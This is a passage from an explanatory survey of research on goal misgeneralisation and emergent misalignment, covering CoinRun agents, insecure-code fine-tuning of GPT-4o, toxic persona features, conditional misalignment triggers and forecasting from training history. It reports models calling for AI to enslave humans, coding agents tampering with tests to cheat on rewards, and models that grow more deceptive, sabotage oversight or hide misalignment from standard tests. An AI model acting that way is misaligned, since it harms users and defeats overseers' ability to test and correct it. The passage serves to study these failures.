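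Alignment researchers had discussed the possibility informally since at least 2016. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) named it and extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization*.

### Losing a skill and changing a goal

The corridor agent starts in cell 1, with the parcel in cell 2 and the lamp in cell 5. If it bumps repeatedly into the end wall, it has lost its capability. If it walks past the parcel and stops at the lamp, it is as capable as ever but has the wrong goal.

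Langosco and colleagues make this distinction precise by comparing two explanations of the path an agent takes. One is that the agent pursues some reward R. The other is that it is a "device" d, a policy with no particular aim. The probability of the path under each explanation is

p_agent(path) = Σ p(path | R) · p(R)

p_device(path) = Σ p(path | d) · p(d)

where the sums run over all the rewards and all the devices under consideration. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns little of the intended reward in a new environment but its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation.

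Suppose a device in the corridor is equally likely to be any possible lookup table. The chance that it takes four steps to the right is (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81. If the agent is equally likely to be heading for any of the five cells, the chance is 1 in 5, because only an agent heading for cell 5 would take all four steps. The path is therefore about 16 times more probable if the agent has a goal, and that goal would be cell 5.

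The researchers tested the definition in a small grid world, using a policy that had always started in one place and finished in another. When they moved the goal and the policy still went to the old position, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the policy was pursuing a goal. When they moved the start and the policy got stuck, the probability was 0.07. In larger environments the possible goals are hard to list and the sums are too long to compute, so in their other experiments the researchers inferred the goal from the agent's behaviour.

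Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to do the task well. Otherwise the failure is one of capability. Their definition does not require the network to represent its goal explicitly.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere within reach.

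The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. As with the parcel and the lamp, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward in training, and the agents had learned something much closer to "go right". The coin still slightly influenced the agents, which missed it a little less often than an agent that ignored it completely and ran into it only by chance.

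The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced how often the agents missed the coin in the test, and larger shares reduced it further. Such a small share is probably enough because the unaltered levels already teach the agent to run and jump, so the altered levels only have to separate two rules that produce the same behaviour in the others. But the researchers knew which two rules to separate because they had designed the ambiguity.

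#### Two parts of one agent, two proxies

These agents have a "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow from each state, and an "actor", which chooses the moves and learns from the critic's estimates. Those estimates might show what the agent is pursuing. In 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to value the end wall.

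To see whether the actor shared this goal, the researchers made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. An observer who had read the critic correctly would have known that the agent didn't value the coin, but would still have mispredicted its next move.

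#### When the proxy is imperfect

In another game, the agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always scarce. The test reversed this ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

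Here the training reward did distinguish the two goals, since collecting a key alone never earned a reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback. That helps explain why the agent sought keys, but it leaves much unexplained. In a maze experiment, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, although colour and shape had been equally good guides in training.

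### Following the wrong guide

The researchers built those environments to produce the failure, but Shah and colleagues also found it in an agent that another team had trained for a different purpose. The agent moved around a three-dimensional world with obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone.

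The researchers replaced the partner with an "anti-expert", which visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert closely and lost more and more reward, doing far worse than if it had moved at random. Its input included its past reward, so it had the information it needed to change course. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. This loss of capability reduced its reward much less than following the anti-expert did.

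The developers had correctly rewarded the agent only for visiting the spheres in the right order, but "follow the partner" had always produced that order. Shah and colleagues stress that their framework shows only that both goals were possible, not which one an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, have since tried to forecast this from an agent's training stages. Shah and colleagues also point out that most known examples were deliberately constructed, so they are weak evidence of how often goal misgeneralisation happens in practice.

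The same paper describes a case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt gave ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. With one or three unknowns, Gopher generated the right number of questions. With none, as in 6 + 2, it generated "What's 6?" and then the correct answer, as if at least one question were required before answering.

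### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Gopher's mistake stays close to its examples. In February 2025, researchers reported a much less intuitive effect in language models, which they called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026) describes the original experiment and follows it up.

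Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning or comment. On new coding requests, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked it eight open questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, recommendations to commit crimes and praise for Nazi ideology. The researchers used another copy of GPT-4o to score each answer for harm, and they discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, and the original model never did.

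The rate was about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1, a newer model, and close to zero for weaker models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that, among open models, the original study found the strongest effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Studies of other open models have mostly found higher rates in larger models, except in Google's Gemma family.

#### The controls

Three comparisons help to identify the cause:

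- GPT-4o trained in the same way on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough by itself.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they did not volunteer harmful answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code models showed the opposite pattern and mostly kept refusing harmful requests.
- Models trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it (for a class on security, say), showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions.

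The last comparison is the most informative because the code is identical. Betley and colleagues infer that the model generalises from the apparent intent behind the answers, which is malicious when an assistant quietly gives people flawed code but helpful when it supplies that code to a teacher. The fine-tuned model seems to have grouped its 6,000 examples with other harmful behaviour, instead of treating them as a special kind of programming.

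The effect does not depend on a developer's earlier safety training. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen model that had only been trained to predict text. The fine-tuned model answered every question with code, so they embedded the questions in a programming task, and some answers were hard to classify. Even so, it gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code.

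#### Whether anyone saw it coming

Nobody appears to have predicted the result. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the discovery as accidental, and Betley and colleagues write that it surprised even researchers in the field. Someone who expected the model only to learn the task, or to get slightly worse at everything else, would have had no reason to ask it about ruling the world.

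The CoinRun agent moves right on nearly every level, so a single wrong goal explains most of what it does. The fine-tuned GPT-4o, by contrast, gives acceptable answers four times out of five, and its bad answers don't serve any common purpose. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and they regard it as a different phenomenon from goal misgeneralisation. Their experiment supports the broader claim that an agent can keep its abilities while its conduct gets worse, but it is weaker evidence that language models acquire a coherent wrong goal that they would pursue over many steps.

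### Why the broad change can be cheaper

Researchers at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Theirs had 2.1 million directions, called features, and they trained it on activations from text of the kind GPT-4o saw in pretraining. They then searched for the features that mattered in four steps:

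1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning it on bad answers.
2. They picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it produced misaligned answers, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned models' activations to see whether it suppressed them.
4. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects and looked at the texts that activated them.

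The most powerful feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. A rise in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the set of models they tested, which covered bad advice on subjects from health to car maintenance.

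The researchers selected the features for their effect on misalignment, so steering with them would be expected to work. The stronger evidence is that the same direction worked in models trained on different subjects, and that an autoencoder trained on pretraining text could find it. GPT-4o had apparently learned to represent such characters before anyone fine-tuned it on bad advice.

Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model can already produce. A malicious character is more likely to write insecure code, so strengthening it makes the training answers more probable and reduces the model's error. The same character also has opinions about ruling the world, which the model then becomes more likely to express. Wang and colleagues also found broad misalignment after using reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers. A reward is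 a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, which suggests that the broad change is easy to produce. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in some of these models' written reasoning.

#### A small calculation

Suppose fine-tuning can change only two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. The first acts on a direction for harmful characters that is available in every conversation with strength 3. The second acts on a direction with strength 1 that is active only in conversations about medicine. The model's score for a harmful answer then rises by

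3a + b in medical conversations, and 3a in all others.

The training data consist entirely of bad medical advice, and fitting them requires the score to rise by 10. Each gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its direction, so a grows three times as fast as b. Training ends at a = 3 and b = 1. The score has then risen by 10 in medical conversations and by 9 in all other conversations, even though the training data included none of the latter.

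A narrow exception, with a = 0 and b = 10, would fit the data equally well, but it takes a larger change to the weights. The sum of squared changes is 100 for the exception and 10 for the broad solution. Gradient descent doesn't find the exception unless something penalises harmful answers on other subjects.

Real models have billions of weights, so the calculation only illustrates the argument. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of solution in actual models. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), that comparison found the general solution much easier to reach, as judged by its efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues also tried to reach a narrower solution by varying the schedule of training step sizes while a Qwen model learned risky financial advice.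 They looked for runs that fitted the advice at least as well as another run but stayed better aligned elsewhere. With 200 or more test questions, the largest such alignment advantage was only about 4 points out of 100.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen2.5 models on the same insecure code in two ways: by training all the weights, and by using LoRA, a popular method that trains only a small number of added weights. With a low limit on those added weights, LoRA strengthened the malicious persona. Training all the weights moved the model slightly away from that persona, apparently because the model had enough capacity to build a dedicated mechanism for insecure code. When the training answers were openly harmful, both methods produced misalignment. A forecast based on the data alone can therefore get even the direction of the change wrong.

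### Other lessons that spread

Insecure code was the first example of a wider pattern, in which a narrow habit in the fine-tuning data turns into broader behaviour. Betley, Cocola and colleagues called this "weird generalisation" in 2025. The habit need not be harmful. Li and colleagues used a dataset of unpopular tastes, in which the assistant says, for instance, that it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. Models trained on it also give misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

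Training on lists of numbers can also produce the effect. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o continue lists of numbers under an instruction to be evil, then removed the instruction and trained a fresh copy on almost 15,000 of the lists. The copy became misaligned. The lists often included numbers such as 666, which offers some explanation, but *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a version without them. The researchers used a misaligned GPT-4.1 to generate the lists and removed every list that contained any of 34 suspect numbers. Training on the remaining lists could still cause misalignment, although a person reading them would have found nothing wrong.

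#### Good data and forgotten safety training

The persona account does not easily explain some cases. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from an online forum. Even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on mathematics problems can break a model's safeguards. It attributes this to curvature in the function that training minimises, which bends training towards the weights that alignment depends on, even when the first steps point elsewhere. A malicious persona seems unlikely to help a model solve equations, so part of what researchers measure as emergent misalignment may be the loss of earlier safety training.

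#### Cheating on the reward

For agents, the most relevant case starts with reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it. For example, a coding agent might tamper with the tests its program has to pass. This can happen without a harmful dataset, because ordinary reward training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat during production training for coding became more broadly misaligned. Further training on human ratings left it misaligned in some contexts but not others. Wang and colleagues got a milder result when they trained models to cheat on real programming problems. These models scored zero on the main test for misalignment, but they were more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and their toxic persona feature was more active.

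### Clean tests and hidden triggers

Early results suggested that emergent misalignment would be easy to repair. Wang and colleagues trained their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of correct code, and misaligned answers almost disappeared. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. They also found that models became visibly misaligned only when at least a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad.

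Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated such repairs in *Conditional misalignment* but changed the test. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the usual questions both in the standard way and with an added instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The added instruction made the questions look a little like the insecure-code data.

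| Model | Share of insecure code | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with the formatting instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Anyone who relied on the standard questions would have judged nearly all these models safe. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples of ordinary conversation could also look aligned on the standard questions, yet still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues related to code.

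The two-weight calculation suggests why. Adding harmless answers on other subjects forces 3a back towards zero, so the model has to fit the bad data through b, the weight for the narrower context. The model therefore learns an exception for that context, which it had no pressure to do before the harmless answers were added. The calculation doesn't explain why the model's behaviour within that context is still worse than anything in its training data.

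The context that triggers misaligned answers can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the 20 per cent that contained fish were poisonous and the rest were safe. The model never gave a misaligned answer to the standard questions. It gave one 8.7 per cent of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3 per cent of the time when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry.

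#### Telling the model that the behaviour is acceptable

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, came from the finding that intent matters. Developers say in the training prompts that the bad behaviour is acceptable, for instance that cheating on the tests is allowed. The model can then learn the behaviour without inferring that it is a malicious assistant. Anthropic has used the technique in production training.

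Dubiński and colleagues confirm that it prevents misalignment on standard questions. However, the statement became a trigger for misalignment, and so did other statements of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning.

The researchers also retested the models trained on insecure code written for educational purposes, which had seemed fine in the original study. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers at a significant rate when a question included a similar remark about education. Stating a benign purpose during training had therefore done more to confine the harmful behaviour to similar prompts than to prevent it.

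Internal measurements may detect some of this hidden misalignment. Wang and colleagues saw a substantial rise in the toxic persona feature when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although their standard test still found no misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers once they asked for Python strings, also with 5 per cent insecure code in the training data. The two teams used different data, so the matching percentages may be a coincidence, but the feature may have been responding to conditional misalignment that the standard questions missed.

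### How uneven the effect is

Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment repeatedly, in the GPT, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and with data on medicine, finance, sport, law and car repair. One model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while remaining 99 per cent coherent. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on covertly harmful answers should now expect some broader damage.

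The question is how much, and where. Li and colleagues argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation, and that it looks mysterious only because people describe it in terms of evil characters. They trained six open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, in 12 combinations. For each of 822 test prompts, they took the activations h that the prompt produced *before* fine-tuning, and compared them with c, the average for the training prompts:

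distance = 1 − (h · c) / (|h| |c|)

The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful the further the prompt was from the training data. The average rank correlation was −0.73 after fine-tuning and close to zero before it, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering. One would expect this from the corridor network, where a correction for one state carries over to another in proportion to how much their inputs overlap.

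The figure probably somewhat overstates the relationship for a single prompt, because the researchers averaged the harm scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. For the three sets of bad advice, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data. Such prompts leave more room for a harmful answer, which may explain part of the correlation. This objection doesn't apply to insecure code, where the researchers found no such tendency.

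Zhang and colleagues used the activations of Qwen models before fine-tuning to predict scores for individual questions. Their predictions explained between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation on held-out questions, which is much better than chance. But they had to fit their predictor to scores from the fine-tuned model, so it could not have served as a warning before anyone trained that model.

#### Format, content and character

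The format of the data matters almost as much as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code, and rewrote insecure code as advice about programming, without changing the content. Across the models and datasets, the versions written as code produced about half as much misalignment as the prose versions on the usual test questions, which are conversational.

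They also tested whether all misaligned models share one internal direction, as earlier work had suggested. In the open model Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model made the medical model more misaligned. A monitor built on one misaligned model could therefore fail on another, and a repair built on one could make another worse.

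Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. As further evidence, they note that when a prompt tells a model to play an evil character, its harmfulness is unrelated to distance from any training data. This rules out a complete switch to an evil character, which would make the model behave badly everywhere. But a character that becomes more active as a prompt looks more like the fine-tuning data would fit the distance results, the conditional triggers and OpenAI's steering experiments. Wang and colleagues had already found that different datasets activate different mixtures of features, and that the mixture for insecure code was unlike the others.

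If the persona account is right, someone who knows that a model has learned from malicious answers can guess the kind of thing it will say on subjects nobody has tested. If the distance account is right, they can rank subjects by how likely the model is to give harmful answers, and should first test prompts that resemble the training data. Neither account reliably predicts how often a new model trained on a new dataset will give harmful answers. Distance also failed to predict whether answers would become more or less harmful when Li and colleagues paraphrased their prompts or added random text to them. A more elaborate measure did predict this, but they had to fit it to the answers of models that were already misaligned.

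## The view that training history predicts how an agent will generalise

Comparing new prompts with the fine-tuning data takes only the last stage of training into account. Some researchers think the whole training pipeline matters, and that someone who knows it can forecast what an agent will pursue in untested situations. Brown and Young used this idea to make numerical forecasts for agents in a simple maze.

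### Preferences that nobody trained

Each maze was an 8 × 8 grid with randomly placed walls and one goal, a coloured shape. The agent saw the maze as a picture. It gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it, and the episode ended after 200 steps. Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) gave 12 possible goals.

The researchers trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red or black goals. This produced 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents, or 108 in all. For later tests they added 190 agents whose training mazes also contained a "distractor", an object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

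Each test maze contained two objects. With an extra colour (green) and two extra shapes (circle and hollow diamond), there were 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

The first 108 agents had only ever seen one object at a time, so their rewards gave them no reason to prefer one object to another. "Go to whatever object is there" would have earned full marks. To see whether the agents had consistent preferences anyway, Brown and Young gave each agent a score for every object and assumed that its choices followed a logistic rule, like the one behind chess ratings:

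P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The rule can't describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences were therefore largely coherent, although nothing in training required this.

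By averaging the scores of all objects with a given feature, the researchers could also estimate how much each agent valued that feature. They found three patterns:

- Some features dominate. The agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, whereas the one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, which is a known tendency of this type of image network. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.
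- Early values persist. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly valued blue objects and diamonds.
- Old values inhibit new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

Because of the third pattern, swapping two training stages could change an agent's final preferences when the goals shared a feature. The researchers saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

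Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". If an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, it will learn little about a light that later appears with the tone, because the tone already predicts the food.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young reproduce these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It simulates the training of a miniature agent that has ten adjustable numbers, called latents, where the real network has 4.8 million weights. The value of an object is

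v = φ · Sw

Here φ has a 1 for the object's colour, a 1 for its shape and a 0 for every other feature, and w is the list of latents. The matrix S determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature changes the value of another.

When the goal is the only object, the miniature agent reaches it with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−v). Training adjusts w to increase

J = p + τ · h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

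The first term favours reaching the goal. The second favours some randomness, which allows for the fact that real agents don't always succeed. The derivative of J with respect to p is 1 + τ log((1 − p)/p). Since log((1 − p)/p) equals −v, this simplifies to 1 − τv, and the gradient with respect to the latents is

(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

The latents therefore move only in the direction Sᵀφ, and they stop when v reaches 1/τ. Geometrically, each stage projects w onto the nearest point where the current goal is worth exactly 1/τ. (This is an approximation, because the simulation stops after 100 steps.)

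The result is simplest if S has entries only on its diagonal, so that each feature has a single salience s and doesn't affect the others. Each of the goal's two features then gains

(1/τ − v) · s² / (sum of s² over both features)

where v is the goal's value when the stage begins. Features that the goal lacks stay as they were.

Suppose red has a salience of 1, cross and ring each have a salience of 2, the target value 1/τ is 5, and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross adds 5 points of value, split in proportion to the squared saliences of 1 and 4, so red gets 1 point and cross gets 4. If the agent then trains on a red ring, that goal is already worth 1 point because it is red. Training adds the missing 4 points, with 0.8 going to red and 3.2 to ring.

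| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of red cross | Value of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Red ring only | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

All three patterns appear here. Shape gains more than colour, the value of the cross survives the second stage, and the ring ends up with less value than it would have had without the first stage. The agent was most recently rewarded for red rings, but it still values the red cross more and picks it about 69 per cent of the time. An observer who looked only at the last stage would expect the opposite. If the stages were swapped, the agent would prefer the red ring. If the first goal had been a blue cross, which shares nothing with the red ring, the final values would be the same in either order.

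### How good the forecasts are

The full model fits 57 numbers: the 55 entries of S, τ, and a starting value for the latents. All 298 agents share these numbers, so the forecasts for two agents differ only because their training differed. The fitted τ is 0.698, which makes the target value about 1.43 and implies an agent reaches a lone goal about 81 per cent of the time. Under the fitted S, training on a red cross gives about two thirds of the added value to the shape, while training on a red diamond gives slightly more than half to the colour. This matches what the researchers saw those agents pursue.

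The researchers compared the model with simpler or different versions. In the table, "error" measures how far the predicted probabilities of the three outcomes (first object, second object, neither) are from the observed ones. For the middle column, they fitted each version only to one-stage agents, then used it to predict the behaviour of two-stage agents.

| Version | Error, all agents | Error, one-stage to two-stage | Preferred object predicted |
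|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Adds values for combinations of features | 0.161 | 0.201 | 85.6% |
| Features don't affect each other | 0.177 | 0.207 | 84.2% |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Gives every outcome the same chance | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

The full model's error was almost the same (0.153) on pipelines that the researchers had not used to fit it. Any model that adds up feature values would have an error of at least 0.125, even if it were fitted separately to each agent's behaviour. The full model therefore achieves almost nine tenths of the improvement over equal chances that is possible for such a model.

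The percentages in the last column somewhat overstate how well the models predict. When the researchers considered only the choice between the two objects and left out episodes in which the agent reached neither, the full model's figure was 79.0 per cent. This is probably the fairer figure to compare with the 89.73 per cent achieved by scores fitted to each agent's own choices. Knowing how an agent was trained therefore helped to predict its choices, but less than watching it choose between other objects did.

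The most encouraging result is that someone who had studied only single training stages could have forecast how agents trained in two stages would turn out. Their error would have been about half that of a forecast giving every outcome equal chances. Developers would need this kind of forecast because they can't try every pipeline.

Ignoring the order of stages worsens predictions surprisingly little. One reason is that only 40 of the 96 two-stage pipelines without distractors could show a strong effect of order. Of the rest, 48 had goals with no feature in common and eight used the same goal twice. Brown and Young conclude that the effects of order are real but explain little of the overall variation, and that their model may not capture them fully.

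The study used one network architecture, one training algorithm, one kind of maze and at most two training stages. It also trained only one agent for each pipeline. The researchers argue that having many similar pipelines partly makes up for this, but they can't say how much two agents with the same history would differ.

The forecasts also depended on knowing the relevant features in advance. The maze's designers knew that only colour and shape could distinguish the objects. Nobody has such a list of features for a language model, whose behaviour might depend on the topic, the prompt's format, the user's apparent intentions or something nobody has thought to measure.

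### Developmental cognitive interpretability

A research programme called developmental cognitive interpretability aims to extend this approach to language models. It describes an agent in terms such as goals, beliefs and motivations, and tries to predict how they change during training. It rests on four assumptions, each more demanding than the last:

1. An agent's behaviour out of distribution has some structure and is not arbitrary.
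2. A few interpretable variables, such as values or goals, can capture that structure.
3. An observer can predict how these variables develop from information about training alone, without examining the trained agent.
4. The observer can learn the links from training to variables, and from variables to behaviour, by studying similar agents, and these links also hold for new pipelines and new situations.

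The maze study supports all four assumptions within its small setting. For language models, there is evidence bearing on the first two: some preferences are consistent, and some traits correspond to simple internal directions. No one has directly demonstrated the third or fourth in language models. Dubiński and colleagues found behaviour that appeared only when a prompt resembled the training data, which shows how difficult this could be. A single value for "harmfulness" would not have predicted that behaviour, and a model with a separate value for every context would have too many numbers to fit.

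### From data to structure to behaviour

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues for a more mathematical version of the same programme. Patterns in the training data shape the structures that form inside a network, and those structures determine how it behaves on new inputs. Most methods for making models safe change the data, for example by choosing better examples or adding human ratings. Developers therefore control the data and care about the behaviour, but don't understand the structures that connect them. Good test results don't reveal those structures, as the two networks that drew the same skull illustrate.

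In the maze, the training reward didn't distinguish between the agents' possible preferences. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a different danger, in which a learner prefers the wrong rule even though the data favour the right one. They take the idea from singular learning theory, which studies an idealised Bayesian learner. After n examples, this learner prefers whichever region of the network's weights has the lowest value of approximately

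n · L + λ · log n

where L is the average error and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. A rule has a low λ if many nearby settings of the weights implement it almost equally well. A complex but accurate rule overtakes a simple but less accurate one only when

n / log n > (difference in λ) / (difference in L)

Suppose the lamp is over the parcel in nearly all of the corridor agent's training. Following the lamp has an average error 0.01 higher than following the parcel, but its λ is 5 lower. The right-hand side is then 500, and the learner needs about 4,200 examples before it prefers the parcel. Until then it prefers the lamp, even though some of the examples it has seen count against following the lamp.

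Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that human values may be an especially hard case because they involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. A shortcut that handles most cases could be much simpler than the intended rule, so training could favour it for a long time. They acknowledge the opposing views that developers can keep relying on trial and error and that networks are too complicated for a theory of this kind. They reply to the first that engineers built early steam engines by trial and error but needed thermodynamics to run them safely at higher pressures. They concede that the understanding needed for safety may be unattainable.

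#### Stages in reinforcement learning

The theory originally applied to learning from a fixed set of examples. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended it to agents by replacing error with regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. The extended theory suggests that training should move in sudden steps from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

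The researchers tested this with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the run they illustrate, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The agent went through three phases:

1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It followed a fixed route towards the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could.
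3. It went straight to the cheese.

At each transition, regret fell sharply and the policy's estimated complexity rose, as the theory predicted. An observer who knew only that the agent had been rewarded for finding cheese would mispredict its behaviour in the first phase, when it appears to be trying to reach the corner. A forecast therefore has to account for both the goal of training and how long each stage lasted.

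This is not yet a forecasting method. The theory predicts the general direction of development but not which simple policy an agent will adopt first. It describes an idealised learner, and its relation to ordinary training is unproven. Its main theorem also needs an extra condition for policies that aren't optimal, including the intermediate ones that matter most here. In every run, the complexity estimate drifted down during the third phase although the policy hardly changed, so a change in the estimate doesn't always mean a change in behaviour.

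### Personas in language models

The best-developed account of how training history shapes a language model is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). Pretraining rewards a network for predicting text by and about many different people and fictional characters, and to do this well, the network has to learn to simulate them. On this account, later training then refines one simulated character, the "Assistant", whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

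*Persona* must be defined before it can support predictions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. People may write formally at work and casually to friends, but their persona and the situation together predict what they will write. *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes personas as bundles of traits that correlate in the pretraining data. If so, training a model to show one trait should strengthen the others in the bundle, much as training on one colour or shape in the maze changed the value of others.

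Marks and colleagues offer a rule for predicting the effect of a training example: ask what sort of character would give this answer in this situation, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. In the strictest version, training works like updating on evidence. Suppose a model initially gives a 98 per cent chance that the Assistant is conscientious and a 2 per cent chance that it is malicious. A conscientious programmer slips a security flaw into code 1 per cent of the time, and a malicious one does so half the time. After one flawed answer, the probability of malice is

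(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 51 per cent

If the user had asked for flawed code, both characters might supply it 90 per cent of the time, so the probability of malice would stay at 2 per cent. This would explain why emergent misalignment depends on the apparent intent behind an answer. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is probably too strong but find the looser rule useful.

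#### Changing the early stages

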